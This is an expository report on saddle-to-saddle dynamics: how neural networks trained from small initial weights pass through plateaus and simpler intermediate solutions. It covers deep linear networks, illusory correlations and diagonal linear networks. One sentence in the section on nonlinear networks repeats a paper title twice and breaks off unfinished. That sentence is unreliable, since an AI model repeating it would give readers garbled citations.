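# Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics: The Intermediate Solutions That Small-Initialization Networks Visit

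## Why training from small weights stalls and then jumps

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern in the training of neural networks that start from very small weights. The network's error stays almost constant for a long time, then drops quickly, and this repeats at lower levels of error until the network fits its task as well as it can. During each flat stretch, the network computes a simpler function than the one it ends with, and the function becomes more complex with each drop. The length of the flat stretches matters because training budgets are finite. As Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned when training stops.

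A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. As the steps shrink towards zero, the weights' movement approaches a smooth path in time. Most of the theory concerns this limit, called gradient flow.

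Gradient flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum, where no small move lowers the loss, or a saddle, where the loss can still fall in some direction. Weights exactly on a saddle stay there, and weights near one move slowly because the gradient is close to zero. This slow movement produces a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. The function the network computes during a plateau is a visited solution. Setting every weight to zero usually puts a network with two or more layers on a saddle, so the initial scale α, the typical size of the weights at the start, affects how close to that saddle training begins.

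### Two weights whose product must reach a target

The smallest network that shows the effect has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies its input first by a weight u and then by a weight v, and the task is to make the product uv equal a positive number s. With the loss ½(s − uv)², gradient flow reads

du/dt = v(s − uv),  dv/dt = u(s − uv).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, both barely move, even though the error s − uv is near its largest. At u = v = 0, neither weight moves. That point is a saddle because the loss falls as the weights leave zero along the line u = v, where it equals ½(s − u²)², and rises along u = −v, where it equals ½(s + u²)².

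Now start both weights at α. The two equations are mirror images, so u and v stay equal. Write a for the product uv. By the product rule, da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a), and since u² = v² = a, this becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive this equation and solve it. Dividing both sides by a(s − a) and integrating from the starting value a0 = α² gives

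ln(a/(s − a)) = ln(a0/(s − a0)) + 2st.

At the halfway point a = s/2 the left side is zero, so the network gets there at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/a0 − 1).

With s = 1, the wait is about 6.9 for a0 = 10^-6 and about 13.8 for a0 = 10^-12. Making the starting product a million times smaller only doubles the wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of a0.

The whole curve is S-shaped, and rising from 10% to 90% of the target takes (1/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2/s, whatever the starting value. Shrinking α therefore lengthens the flat part but not the jump. The product still grows exponentially during the flat part, but this barely changes the loss until the product is a noticeable fraction of the target. With s = 1 and a0 = 10^-6, the product grows ten-thousandfold by time 4.6, to 0.01, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

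By contrast, a single weight w trained to equal s follows dw/dt = s − w. No small factor multiplies the error, so w moves fastest at the start and approaches s exponentially, with no plateau or saddle.

| Start (s = 1) | Time to 10% of target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, α = 10^-3 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Two weights, α = 10^-6 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| One weight, from zero | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

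Assuming u = v loses little generality. While the product is below its target, the sum u + v grows and the difference u − v shrinks, so two small unequal weights become nearly equal long before the jump. If the weights start with exactly u = −v, they converge to the saddle and stay there, but this almost never happens with a random start.

### How long it takes to leave a saddle

The same reasoning works near most saddles. Close to one, the gradient is approximately a linear function of the displacement from it, so the displacement splits into independent directions, each with its own rate. In some directions it shrinks. In a direction with growth rate λ, a displacement δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t, and it reaches size 1 when

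t ≈ (1/λ) ln(1/δ).

The escape time is the time from arrival near a saddle until the weights have moved a fixed distance away. Choosing a different distance only adds a constant. For the two weights, λ = s and δ is about α, so the escape time is about (1/s) ln(1/α). If we divide training time by ln(1/α), the two-weight jump happens at about 1/s however small α is. The jump's real duration is fixed, so its duration in rescaled time shrinks to zero as α goes to zero.

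Two recent papers apply the rule to nonlinear networks. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), or *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026)

One paper studies a network of p neurons that square their input, trained on examples labeled by a second network of p* neurons. On the plateau, the overlap between a neuron in the first network and a neuron in the second grows exponentially at the constant rate 8/(pp*), which determines the escape time. The overlaps among the first network's own neurons grow exponentially at the rate 16/(p(p + 2)), so they stay at zero if the neurons start out mutually perpendicular. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two neurons that pass positive inputs through and block negative ones. From small weights, they first approach a saddle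 on a shared axis and then have to split apart. For a class of starting weights that small random initialization produces with constant probability, the escape time is logarithmic in the size of the initial split. The number of input dimensions mainly affects this escape time and has little effect on the descent that follows.

The wait is logarithmic only if there is a direction in which the displacement grows at a rate proportional to its size. A product of three small weights has no such direction at zero, because each weight moves at a speed proportional to the product of the other two. The wait therefore grows much faster than logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

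### From one target to several

A network with many inputs and outputs must learn a matrix instead of a single number s. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of modes. Each mode pairs one input direction with one output direction, and its singular value measures its strength. The input directions are all perpendicular, and so are the output directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of modes it contains.

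The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two modes. The stronger mode, with singular value 4, responds to the sum of the two inputs and drives both outputs equally. Its matrix has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The weaker mode, with singular value 2, responds to the difference between the inputs and drives the outputs in opposite directions. Its matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Suppose a two-layer linear network, which only multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, has to learn this matrix from uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Saxe and colleagues show that if the initial weights line up with the modes, the strength of each mode follows the two-weight equation independently, with its singular value as s. In their simulations, small random weights follow nearly the same curves. With α = 10^-3, the stronger mode reaches half its strength at time 1.9 and the weaker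 at 3.6. At time 2.7 the strengths are about 3.99 and 0.05, so the network computes almost exactly the rank-one matrix of twos. By then, half the summed squared error over the matrix entries has fallen from 10 to about 2, and it stays there until the second mode grows and brings it to zero. The matrix of twos is one of the intermediate solutions the network visits, and the weights that encode it lie near a second saddle.

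The second plateau is shorter than it would be from a fresh start, because the weaker mode has been growing since time zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove a general version of this for random starts. When the weights along the strongest mode, with singular value s1, reach order 1, those along the next, with singular value s2, have size of order α^(1 − s2/s1). Here that is the square root of 10^-3, about 0.03. Growing from 0.03 to 1 at rate 2 takes 1.7 units of time, which is the gap between the two jumps. If the singular values were equal, both modes would emerge together and there would be no second plateau.

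Research on plateaus predates this theory. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla trained a network with three hidden units on the outputs of another such network. The hidden units first became hard to tell apart, and the error stalled until tiny differences in the random start grew and each unit specialized. The initial weights were of ordinary size, but their asymmetry was at most 10^-12, which suggests that closeness to a saddle matters more than small weights. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999), Fukumizu and Amari traced plateaus to the way a larger network contains the zero-gradient points of a smaller one. Jacot, Ged and colleagues introduced the name in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), where they conjectured that deep linear networks with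 vanishing initial weights pass through saddles of increasing rank.

### How large initial weights avoid the plateaus

The equation da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) holds for any two weights, whatever their sizes and whether or not they are equal. If u starts at 10 and v at 0, with s = 1, the product starts at zero, much as it does with tiny weights, but the factor multiplying the error is now 100. The product approaches its target exponentially and is halfway there at time 0.007. The weights barely change in the process, with v moving to about 0.1 and u moving by about 0.0005.

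Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Throughout training, a lazy network stays close to its linearization, the straight-line approximation around its starting weights. They showed that scale causes this behavior. Almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy if you multiply that output by a large enough factor. Very wide networks often have such a scale, but not always. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes infinitely wide networks that are not lazy and can do better than lazy ones.

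The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the weights change enough to reshape what the hidden units respond to. Small initial weights lead to feature learning, but they also produce the plateaus. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network to match a three-neuron teacher network in 100 dimensions, and it performed worse on new data when its initial weights were larger. Their convolutional image classifiers also performed worse under lazy training.

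At ordinary network sizes, the transition between lazy and feature learning is gradual. Zhang and colleagues found that as the initial scale increases, the plateaus get shorter, but the network still learns roughly in order of complexity. They also found an exception to the usual assumption that a smooth loss curve means lazy learning. If a linear network starts with large weights of the right rank, its loss drops exponentially fast, but it still ends at the low-rank solution typical of feature learning.

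### When an ability is transient

A network that passes through simpler solutions during training might be able to do something at one of them that it cannot do at the end. A transient capability is an ability whose score rises when the network reaches one of these solutions and falls when it moves on. We can test for one by scoring the ability the same way at each visited solution, in the order training reaches them, and checking whether the score rises and then falls.

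In the two-mode matrix example, when only the first input is on, the first output is 0 at the zero solution, 2 at the rank-one solution and 3 at the end, while the second output is 0, 2 and 1. If an ability means producing at least 1.5 on a given output, the network gains both abilities at the rank-one solution, then keeps the one on the first output and loses the one on the second. Leaving a solution therefore does not necessarily mean losing what the network could do there. The stronger mode stays at full strength after the weaker one joins it, and a response falls only where the weaker mode's contribution has the opposite sign.

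Saxe and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in a network's predictions of single facts and showed that it can happen whenever two modes contribute to a prediction with opposite signs. The total error never increases, because gradient flow cannot raise the loss. A score that tracks the training loss therefore can't get worse, so a transient capability has to concern particular examples, inputs outside the training data, or a task that the loss does not measure. Choosing a score also means deciding what counts as an ability. By the standard of the training task, the second output should be 1, so the 2 that the network produces at the rank-one solution is a mistake.

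## A deep linear network learning a hierarchy of concepts

Saxe and colleagues developed their theory to explain how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and their knowledge can change little for a long time and then reorganize abruptly. A two-layer linear network shows both patterns when it learns which items have which properties. Its equations have an exact solution, so we can calculate which simpler functions it computes along the way and how long it keeps each one.

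The network has one input for each item, set to 1 when that item is present and 0 otherwise, and one output for each property. A weight matrix W1 maps the inputs to a hidden layer, and a second matrix W2 maps the hidden layer to the outputs, so the network multiplies its input by W2W1. A network with a single weight matrix could compute the same functions, so the extra layer changes only how the network learns them.

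### Why the modes grow independently

The exact solution requires whitened inputs: any two different inputs have an average product of zero, and all inputs have the same average square. Showing the items one at a time, equally often, satisfies this. Let M be the matrix whose columns list each item's properties. In suitable units of time, gradient flow is

dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(M − W2W1),  dW2/dt = (M − W2W1)W1ᵀ.

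Now write M = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds their singular values. Suppose the weights start in the form W1 = R√A Vᵀ and W2 = U√A Rᵀ, where A is diagonal and R is any rotation of the hidden layer. The product W2W1 is then UAVᵀ and the error is U(S − A)Vᵀ, so the first equation becomes

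dW1/dt = R√A(S − A)Vᵀ.

The right side has the same form as W1, so the directions stay fixed and only A changes. Each diagonal entry a obeys da/dt = 2a(s − a), which is the two-weight equation again. Each mode therefore follows its own S-shaped curve at a speed set by its singular value.

If the singular values differ and the starting value a0 is small enough, the k strongest modes reach full strength while the rest are still close to zero. The network then computes the sum of M's k strongest modes, which is the rank-k matrix with the smallest summed squared error. Training passes through the best rank-1 fit, then the best rank-2 fit, and so on.

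Saxe and colleagues generate hierarchical data by passing each property down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance that it changes along each branch. They calculate that the modes of this data follow the tree's branches and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. Rogers and McClelland had earlier simulated a nonlinear network whose internal representations split in the same order.

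The network learns broad categories first only because they produce the strongest modes in this data. With different data, a middle level of the tree can have the strongest modes, and the network then learns that level first. This happens, for example, when categories at that level have opposite properties rather than merely different ones.

### A salmon that flies for a while

This example uses four items from Saxe and colleagues: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can move. The canary can also fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

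The strongest mode of this table has singular value √3. It responds equally to the two animals, and it drives "can move" twice as strongly as "can fly" and "can swim". Another mode, with singular value 1, responds to the difference between canary and salmon, raising "can fly" and lowering "can swim". The last two modes, also with singular value 1, connect the oak to bark and the rose to petals. The three weaker modes are equally strong, so they grow together if they start at the same size, and the network goes straight from rank 1 to rank 4.

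| Prediction | At the start | Rank-1 solution | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary can move | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon can move | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Canary can fly | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Salmon can fly | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Salmon can swim | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Oak has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the rank-1 solution, the network gives both animals the same properties and gives the plants none. It predicts that salmon fly with strength 0.5, although no training example paired a salmon with flight. The canary–salmon mode later adds −0.5, which returns this prediction to 0.

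The false prediction appears because a single mode produces the predictions for both animals. Over the six entries for whether each animal moves, flies and swims, the summed squared error falls from 4 to 1 in the first jump. The errors on movement disappear, and the errors on the canary's flight and the salmon's swimming shrink. These reductions outweigh the new squared errors of 0.25 each on the salmon's flight and the canary's swimming.

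The half-strength formula for two weights also gives the timing here. Starting from a0 = 10^-6, the first mode reaches half its strength at about 4.1 and the others at 6.9. Starting from a0 = 10^-12, these times are about 8.1 and 13.8. The smaller start widens the gap between the jumps from 2.8 to 5.7, so the network's output for the salmon's flight gets closer to its plateau value, peaking at 0.499 instead of 0.47.

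Saxe and colleagues call such predictions illusory correlations and compare them to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. No experience supports these beliefs, so they would be hard to explain if children learned by steadily accumulating separate facts. In the network, the false prediction results from reducing the total error as fast as possible. The comparison is qualitative. The data behind their plot of the salmon also have a mode common to all four items, so two modes raise the flight prediction before a third lowers it.

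Generalization to new facts changes in a similar way. Suppose we teach the network that canaries have a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. Other items then acquire the property to the extent that their hidden activity resembles the canary's. At the rank-1 solution, the canary and the salmon produce identical hidden activity, so the salmon gets the property with strength 1. The formula of Saxe and colleagues gives a strength of only 2 − √3, or about 0.27, at the end of training. This lower value is closer to the truth if only birds have the property, but the earlier value is right if all animals do.

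### Why one weight matrix gives no false beliefs

On the same data, a network with a single weight matrix learns each entry separately, like the single weight discussed earlier. A prediction that starts at zero and should be zero stays at zero. Saxe and colleagues use this to prove that such a network never shows illusory correlations. All of its modes approach their targets at the same relative speed, so one mode is never complete while another is missing.

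The proof depends on whitened inputs. Suppose two inputs of equal variance have correlation 0.9, and the output should copy only the second. Gradient flow on a single layer of weights from zero first gives weight to both inputs, because both predict the output. The weight on the irrelevant input rises to 0.40 before falling back to zero. A false prediction can therefore appear and disappear without depth. The second layer adds the plateau, so the false prediction can last longer when the initial weights are smaller.

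### How small the initial weights must be

How small the initial values must be depends on how close the singular values are. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) counts two modes as separate steps if the stronger one nearly reaches its target before the weaker one has changed much, and gives upper and lower bounds on the largest initial value that allows this. For two layers, the required initial value shrinks exponentially as the ratio r of the larger singular value to the smaller approaches 1, with an exponent of order 1/(r − 1).

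The exact solution shows how small a0 must be for the stronger mode to reach 90% of its target before the weaker one reaches 10%. In the animal example, where the ratio of the singular values is √3, a0 must be below about 10^-4, so weights of size 0.01 are enough. If the weaker singular value stays at 1 and the stronger one is only 1.1, a0 must be below about 3 × 10^-21.

Gissin and colleagues proved similar bounds for gradient descent with finite steps. Their results cover pairs of modes at a finite initial scale, but the weights must start as multiples of the identity matrix and the loss must depend on every entry of the target. They also found that the requirement for small initial weights is much milder in networks with three or more layers.

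### Proofs for less convenient data

The derivation above assumed whitened inputs and initial weights that line up with the modes. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien relaxed the first assumption in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019), allowing inputs with unequal variances as long as the input directions of the modes nearly coincide with the principal directions of the inputs. They still assumed that the initial weights line up with the modes.

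Under these conditions, they proved that as α goes to zero, each mode's strength becomes a step function of rescaled time that jumps at 1/σ, where σ is the mode's singular value in the covariance between inputs and outputs. They also proved that gradient descent with finite steps follows the same sequence when the directions match exactly, provided the step size is small compared with both the largest singular value and the gaps between neighboring ones.

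Gidel and colleagues also measured how far real data depart from these assumptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch between the two sets of directions was about 0.03 for the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet, while the departure from whitened inputs was about 0.7 for all three. The new assumption is clearly more realistic, but the theorem requires the mismatch to shrink faster than any power of α, and no fixed dataset with a nonzero mismatch meets that condition.

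Unequal variances also mean that the solutions the network visits are not always the best fits of their rank. If the input direction of a mode has variance λ, learning the mode lowers the loss by σ²/(2λ), but σ alone determines when it jumps. A mode with σ = 2 and λ = 8 jumps before one with σ = 1 and λ = 1, although it lowers the loss by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the network visits a rank-1 solution that is not the best one. For whitened inputs, and for linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, the modes that lower the loss most do jump first.

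Dropping the alignment assumption makes the problem harder because the directions now move during training. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how the singular values change for any smooth enough loss (technically, any analytic one). They assume only that the layers start balanced, which for two layers means W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ. If σ is a singular value of the product W2W1, with output direction u and input direction v, then

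dσ/dt = 2σg,

where g measures how fast the loss falls as the matrix uvᵀ is added to the product. For whitened inputs and matching directions, g is s − σ, which gives the earlier equation.

The factor σ explains why small singular values grow slowly regardless of the data. It does not determine the sequence of solutions that training visits, because g depends on directions that are also changing. Arora and colleagues proved that if the directions stop moving, they line up with those of the gradient. They did not prove that training passes through solutions of rank 1, 2 and so on, and their evidence for this sequence is experimental. When they trained networks to fill in a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 of its entries, the singular values stayed small for a while and then rose quickly.

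### Greedy low-rank learning

Filling in a matrix is a case of matrix sensing, in which a network has to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Many matrices may fit the measurements equally well, so the order in which a network visits solutions can determine which one it learns. If a rank-1 matrix already fits all the measurements, training may stop before reaching a higher rank.

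Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, compared gradient flow from tiny weights with an explicit procedure called greedy low-rank learning. They study products of the form UUᵀ, where U is the weight matrix, and allow any smooth convex loss on the product. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start from the zero matrix and find the direction in which adding a small rank-1 matrix lowers the loss fastest.
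2. Add a tiny column to U in that direction, and run gradient descent on all the columns until it stops.
3. If the result minimizes the loss over all matrices of the form UUᵀ, return it. Otherwise, repeat from the new point with one more column.

Every column can change in each round, so adding a new component can alter the earlier ones. The visited solutions are truncated versions of the final matrix in the animal example, but they need not be in other cases.

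Li and colleagues proved, for very general losses, that gradient flow follows the first round as α goes to zero. The proof requires that one direction lower the loss faster than all the others, and that the initial weights have a component along it that does not vanish relative to their overall size. To extend the result to later rounds, Li and colleagues assume, without proof, that the weights have a similar component along the fastest direction out of each saddle when they arrive near it. In experiments on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible, the path of gradient descent approached the greedy path as the initial weights shrank.

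Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a 4-by-4 matrix with six visible entries. One completion has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400, and another has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights reaches the rank-1 completion, because the first step of training ends there with no error left.

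The later steps are easier to prove when the measurements preserve enough information about the matrix. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) explains that many such proofs use the fact that, with enough random measurements, the gradient is close to what it would be if the whole matrix were observed. Under a condition of this kind, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent* that gradient descent for matrix sensing, started from a small initialization, passes through solutions of increasing rank until it recovers the unknown matrix.

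*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025), by Min and Vidal, also covers the whole path, for a fully visible matrix and again for products of the form UUᵀ. The initial weights no longer have to line up with the modes. For each k, the paper identifies a time interval during which the product stays within a chosen distance of the best rank-k fit.

### Directions align before the loss moves

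Small random weights do not start aligned with the modes, but the solution for aligned weights still describes them well because they align during the first plateau. While the weights are tiny, the strongest mode grows relative to the next by a factor of e^((s1 − s2)t). The time needed for alignment does not depend on α, while the time until the first jump grows with ln(1/α). With a small enough initialization, the weights align long before the loss visibly changes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this silent alignment in 2022.

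Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out both stages from a random start with whitened inputs. The second layer starts at zero, and the hidden units start with small input weights in random, mutually perpendicular directions. In the limit of small α, the squared distance between the network's k leading directions and those of the data shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), up to a constant. For the shared animal mode, this factor is about 1/400 by time 4.1, when the mode, starting from a0 = 10^-6, reaches half its strength.

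Their Theorem 11 gives the sequence of solutions the network visits. At time ln(1/α)/x, in the limit as α goes to zero, a network with enough hidden units has fully learned every mode with a singular value above x and none of those below. A mode with singular value s is therefore learned at time 1/s, measured in units of ln(1/α), and between these times the network computes M without the weaker modes. Gidel and colleagues had found the same times for aligned initial weights, and the new derivation shows that they also hold for random initial directions.

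Martin and colleagues study large networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion and the nonzero singular values fill a continuous range. If the network grows first and α shrinks afterwards, the separate jumps merge into a continuous front that moves from the largest singular values to the smallest. The front reaches singular value x at time ln(1/α)/x, when the remaining loss comes entirely from the singular values below x. The loss stays flat until the front reaches the top of the range, then declines without further plateaus. If the hidden layer is too narrow to represent every mode, the front stops once the network has used all its available rank.

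Closely spaced singular values also slow the alignment. When the singular values have a gap, the directions above it separate exponentially fast from those below. Without a gap, the guaranteed rate is only 1/t, because neighboring modes grow at almost the same speed.

For a network of fixed size with distinct singular values, the steps return if α is small enough, but the required α quickly becomes unrealistically small. Two neighboring modes with singular values near s, separated by Δ, jump at times that differ by about Δ ln(1/α)/s². Each jump takes about 2.2/s, so the steps are separate only if ln(1/α) exceeds about 2.2s/Δ. With 500 singular values spread evenly between 0 and 2, neighbors near 1 differ by 0.004, which requires α to be around 10^-240. Even in a simulation with 500 inputs and weights of order 10^-20, Martin and colleagues compared the loss with the prediction for a smooth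 front rather than a staircase.

Clear plateaus in a large linear network thus require gaps between the data's singular values as well as small initial weights. Hierarchical data can have these gaps, because modes at the same level of a balanced tree have similar singular values, while the values for different levels are well separated. If the data has a few strong modes and many weaker ones with closely spaced singular values, the loss would fall in distinct steps and then decline smoothly. If the weaker modes come from sampling noise, the network fits noise during the smooth decline.

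## Sparse regression with a diagonal linear network

In the animal example, a mode that reaches full strength stays there. A simpler network, which gives each input its own pair of weights, can learn a coefficient, return it to zero and relearn it with the opposite sign. For almost any regression data, theory predicts every solution this network visits during training and when each jump occurs.

The task is linear regression. Each of n training examples has d input features and one output. To predict the output, the network multiplies each feature by a coefficient β_i and adds up the results. The loss L(β) is the sum of the squared errors divided by 2n. A diagonal linear network writes each coefficient as a product, β_i = u_i v_i, or β = u ⊙ v in vector form, and trains u and v instead of β. Its weight matrices have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, so each feature passes through its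 own hidden unit. With one feature, this is the two-weight network introduced at the start of the report's theory. When features are correlated, their pairs (u_i, v_i) affect one another through the shared error.

### Each saddle is a fit to some of the features

The slope of the loss in u_i is v_i ∂L/∂β_i, and the slope in v_i is u_i ∂L/∂β_i. Training can stop only where, for every feature, either ∂L/∂β_i is zero or both u_i and v_i are zero. At such a point, some coefficients are zero and the rest form the least-squares fit that uses only their own features. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that all these points are saddles except the global minima.

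A set of d features has 2^d subsets, so 20 features give about a million candidate solutions, and training visits only some of them.

### A running sum between −1 and 1

Write g_i for −∂L/∂β_i, the downhill slope in coefficient i. Pesme and Flammarion start every u_i at √2α and every v_i at 0, so all coefficients start at zero. Gradient flow is then

du_i/dt = v_i g_i,  dv_i/dt = u_i g_i.

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that u_i + v_i grows at rate g_i, while u_i − v_i shrinks at the same rate. Let G_i be the integral of g_i since the start of training. Then u_i + v_i = √2α e^(G_i) and u_i − v_i = √2α e^(−G_i). The product u_i v_i is a quarter of the difference between the squares of these two expressions, so

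β_i = (α²/2)(e^(2G_i) − e^(−2G_i)).

In ordinary linear regression, the gradient changes β_i directly, at speed g_i. In a diagonal linear network, it changes G_i at that speed, and β_i depends exponentially on G_i. This is a mirror flow, meaning that the gradient acts on a transformed version of the coefficients. Azulay and colleagues put diagonal networks in this form in 2021.

Now measure time in units of ln(1/α) and divide G_i by ln(1/α) too. The result, s_i, is the running sum of the downhill slopes over rescaled time. Unless s_i is close to zero, the size of the coefficient is approximately

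|β_i| ≈ ½ α^(2(1 − |s_i|)).

As α goes to zero, this expression goes to zero if |s_i| is below 1 and to infinity if |s_i| is above 1. Pesme and Flammarion prove that the coefficients stay bounded, so in the limit s_i stays between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be nonzero only when s_i is −1 or 1, and it then has the same sign as s_i. At either value, the coefficient can have any size. For example, with α = 10^-100, a coefficient that grows from 0.01 to 1 changes s_i by only 0.01.

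This determines the path. While the network stays at one solution, the slopes are constant, so each s_i changes linearly with time. The network has to leave when some s_i is about to cross −1 or 1.

### The algorithm

Pesme and Flammarion turn these conditions into a procedure that computes the visited solutions without training a network:

1. Start with β = 0, s = 0 and rescaled time t = 0.
2. Compute the slopes g at the current β. If they are all zero, stop.
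3. For each coefficient with a nonzero slope, divide the distance from s_i to the limit it is moving towards by |g_i|. Let Δ be the smallest of these waiting times. Add Δ to t and Δg to s.
4. Replace β by the least-squares fit in which β_i ≥ 0 where s_i = 1, β_i ≤ 0 where s_i = −1, and β_i = 0 everywhere else. Return to step 2.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes step 3 as dividing a distance by a speed. A coefficient that does not finish first on one plateau starts the next with the distance it has already covered.

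The sign conditions in step 4 follow from the continuity of s. A coefficient can change from positive to negative only if its running sum travels from 1 to −1, which takes at least one whole plateau. The same conclusion follows from the weights. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) that gradient flow keeps u_i² − v_i² at its starting value of 2α². So when the product u_i v_i passes through zero, u_i and v_i must be back at their tiny initial values, and the coefficient has to grow from there again.

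Pesme and Flammarion's main theorem is that gradient flow converges to this sequence as α goes to zero, uniformly over any closed interval of rescaled time that contains no jump. The theorem requires the data to be in general position, which holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. It gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the match between gradient flow and the sequence gets worse after each saddle.

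The loss falls strictly at every step, so the procedure never returns to an earlier solution and must end. The only known bound on the number of steps is roughly the number of possible subsets, and nobody knows whether the worst case is exponential in d. Burger and colleagues had already published the procedure in 2013 as a method for compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, without any connection to neural networks.

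### A coefficient learned with the wrong sign

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate the procedure with two features, two examples and true coefficients (−0.2, 2). The solutions they list require XᵀX to have rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), where each row of X holds one example's features. Copies of the paper that give the last entry as −0.2 contain a misprint, because that entry is a sum of squares and can't be negative. One dataset that fits has one example with features (1, 0.2) and output 0.2, and another with features (0, 0.245) and output 0.49.

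| Rescaled time | Visited solution | Slopes g | Running sums at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.08) | (1, 0.8) | 0.07 |
| 10 to 13.3 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.06) | (1, 1) | 0.06 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | (0, 1.6) | (−0.06, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.006 |
| After 46.7 | (−0.2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

At the start, both slopes are positive. The first is positive even though its coefficient should end up negative, because the first feature is correlated with the second, which has a large positive effect on the output. Until the second coefficient switches on, the first feature partly accounts for that effect. The first running sum reaches 1 at time 10, and the network jumps to the best fit that uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of 0.2.

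The second running sum has by then reached 0.8. It grows at a rate of 0.06, so it reaches 1 after another 3.3 units of time. With both sums at 1, each coefficient can be positive or zero but not negative, so the network cannot jump to (−0.2, 2). It jumps instead to the best allowed fit, (0, 1.6), and the first coefficient returns to zero.

The first running sum now has to move from 1 to −1 at speed 0.06. This takes 33.3 units of time, the longest plateau of the three, although the loss is already less than a tenth of its initial value. The first coefficient then becomes nonzero again, with the correct sign.

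As with the salmon, predictions for particular inputs can get worse even though the loss falls at every jump. In the dataset above, the network fits the first example exactly at (0.2, 0), misses it by 0.12 at (0, 1.6), and fits it exactly again at the end. For a new input with first feature 1 and second feature 0, the correct output is −0.2, and the network's error goes from 0.2 to 0.4, back to 0.2, and finally to 0.

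These plateaus are easier to see when α is smaller. In ordinary training time, the first coefficient takes about 22 units to rise from 10% to 90% of 0.2, regardless of α. The plateau at (0.2, 0) lasts about 3.3 ln(1/α), which is 23 units for α = 10^-3 and 92 for α = 10^-12. At α = 10^-3, the second jump would begin almost as soon as the first one ended. Pesme and Flammarion use values of α from 10^-10 down to 10^-120 in their simulations.

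### Why the steepest curvature gives the wrong path

Near a saddle, a coefficient that is off grows at a rate set by |g_i|, so the loss curves downward most steeply along the coefficient with the largest |g_i|. In a diagonal network, the first jump follows this direction because all pairs of weights start at the same size. Pesme and Flammarion describe it as a common belief that training follows the steepest direction from each saddle to the next, and they cite Jacot and colleagues, who showed that training leaves the saddle at zero along the fastest escape path.

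The curvature rule can fail from the second jump onwards. Suppose there are three features, scaled so that XᵀX/n has ones on its diagonal. The first two have correlation 0.6, the third is uncorrelated with both, and the slopes at zero are (1, 0.9, 0.5). At time 1 the first coefficient switches on, the network moves to (1, 0, 0), and the slopes become (0, 0.3, 0.5). The third direction is now the steepest, so the rule predicts a jump to (1, 0, 0.5).

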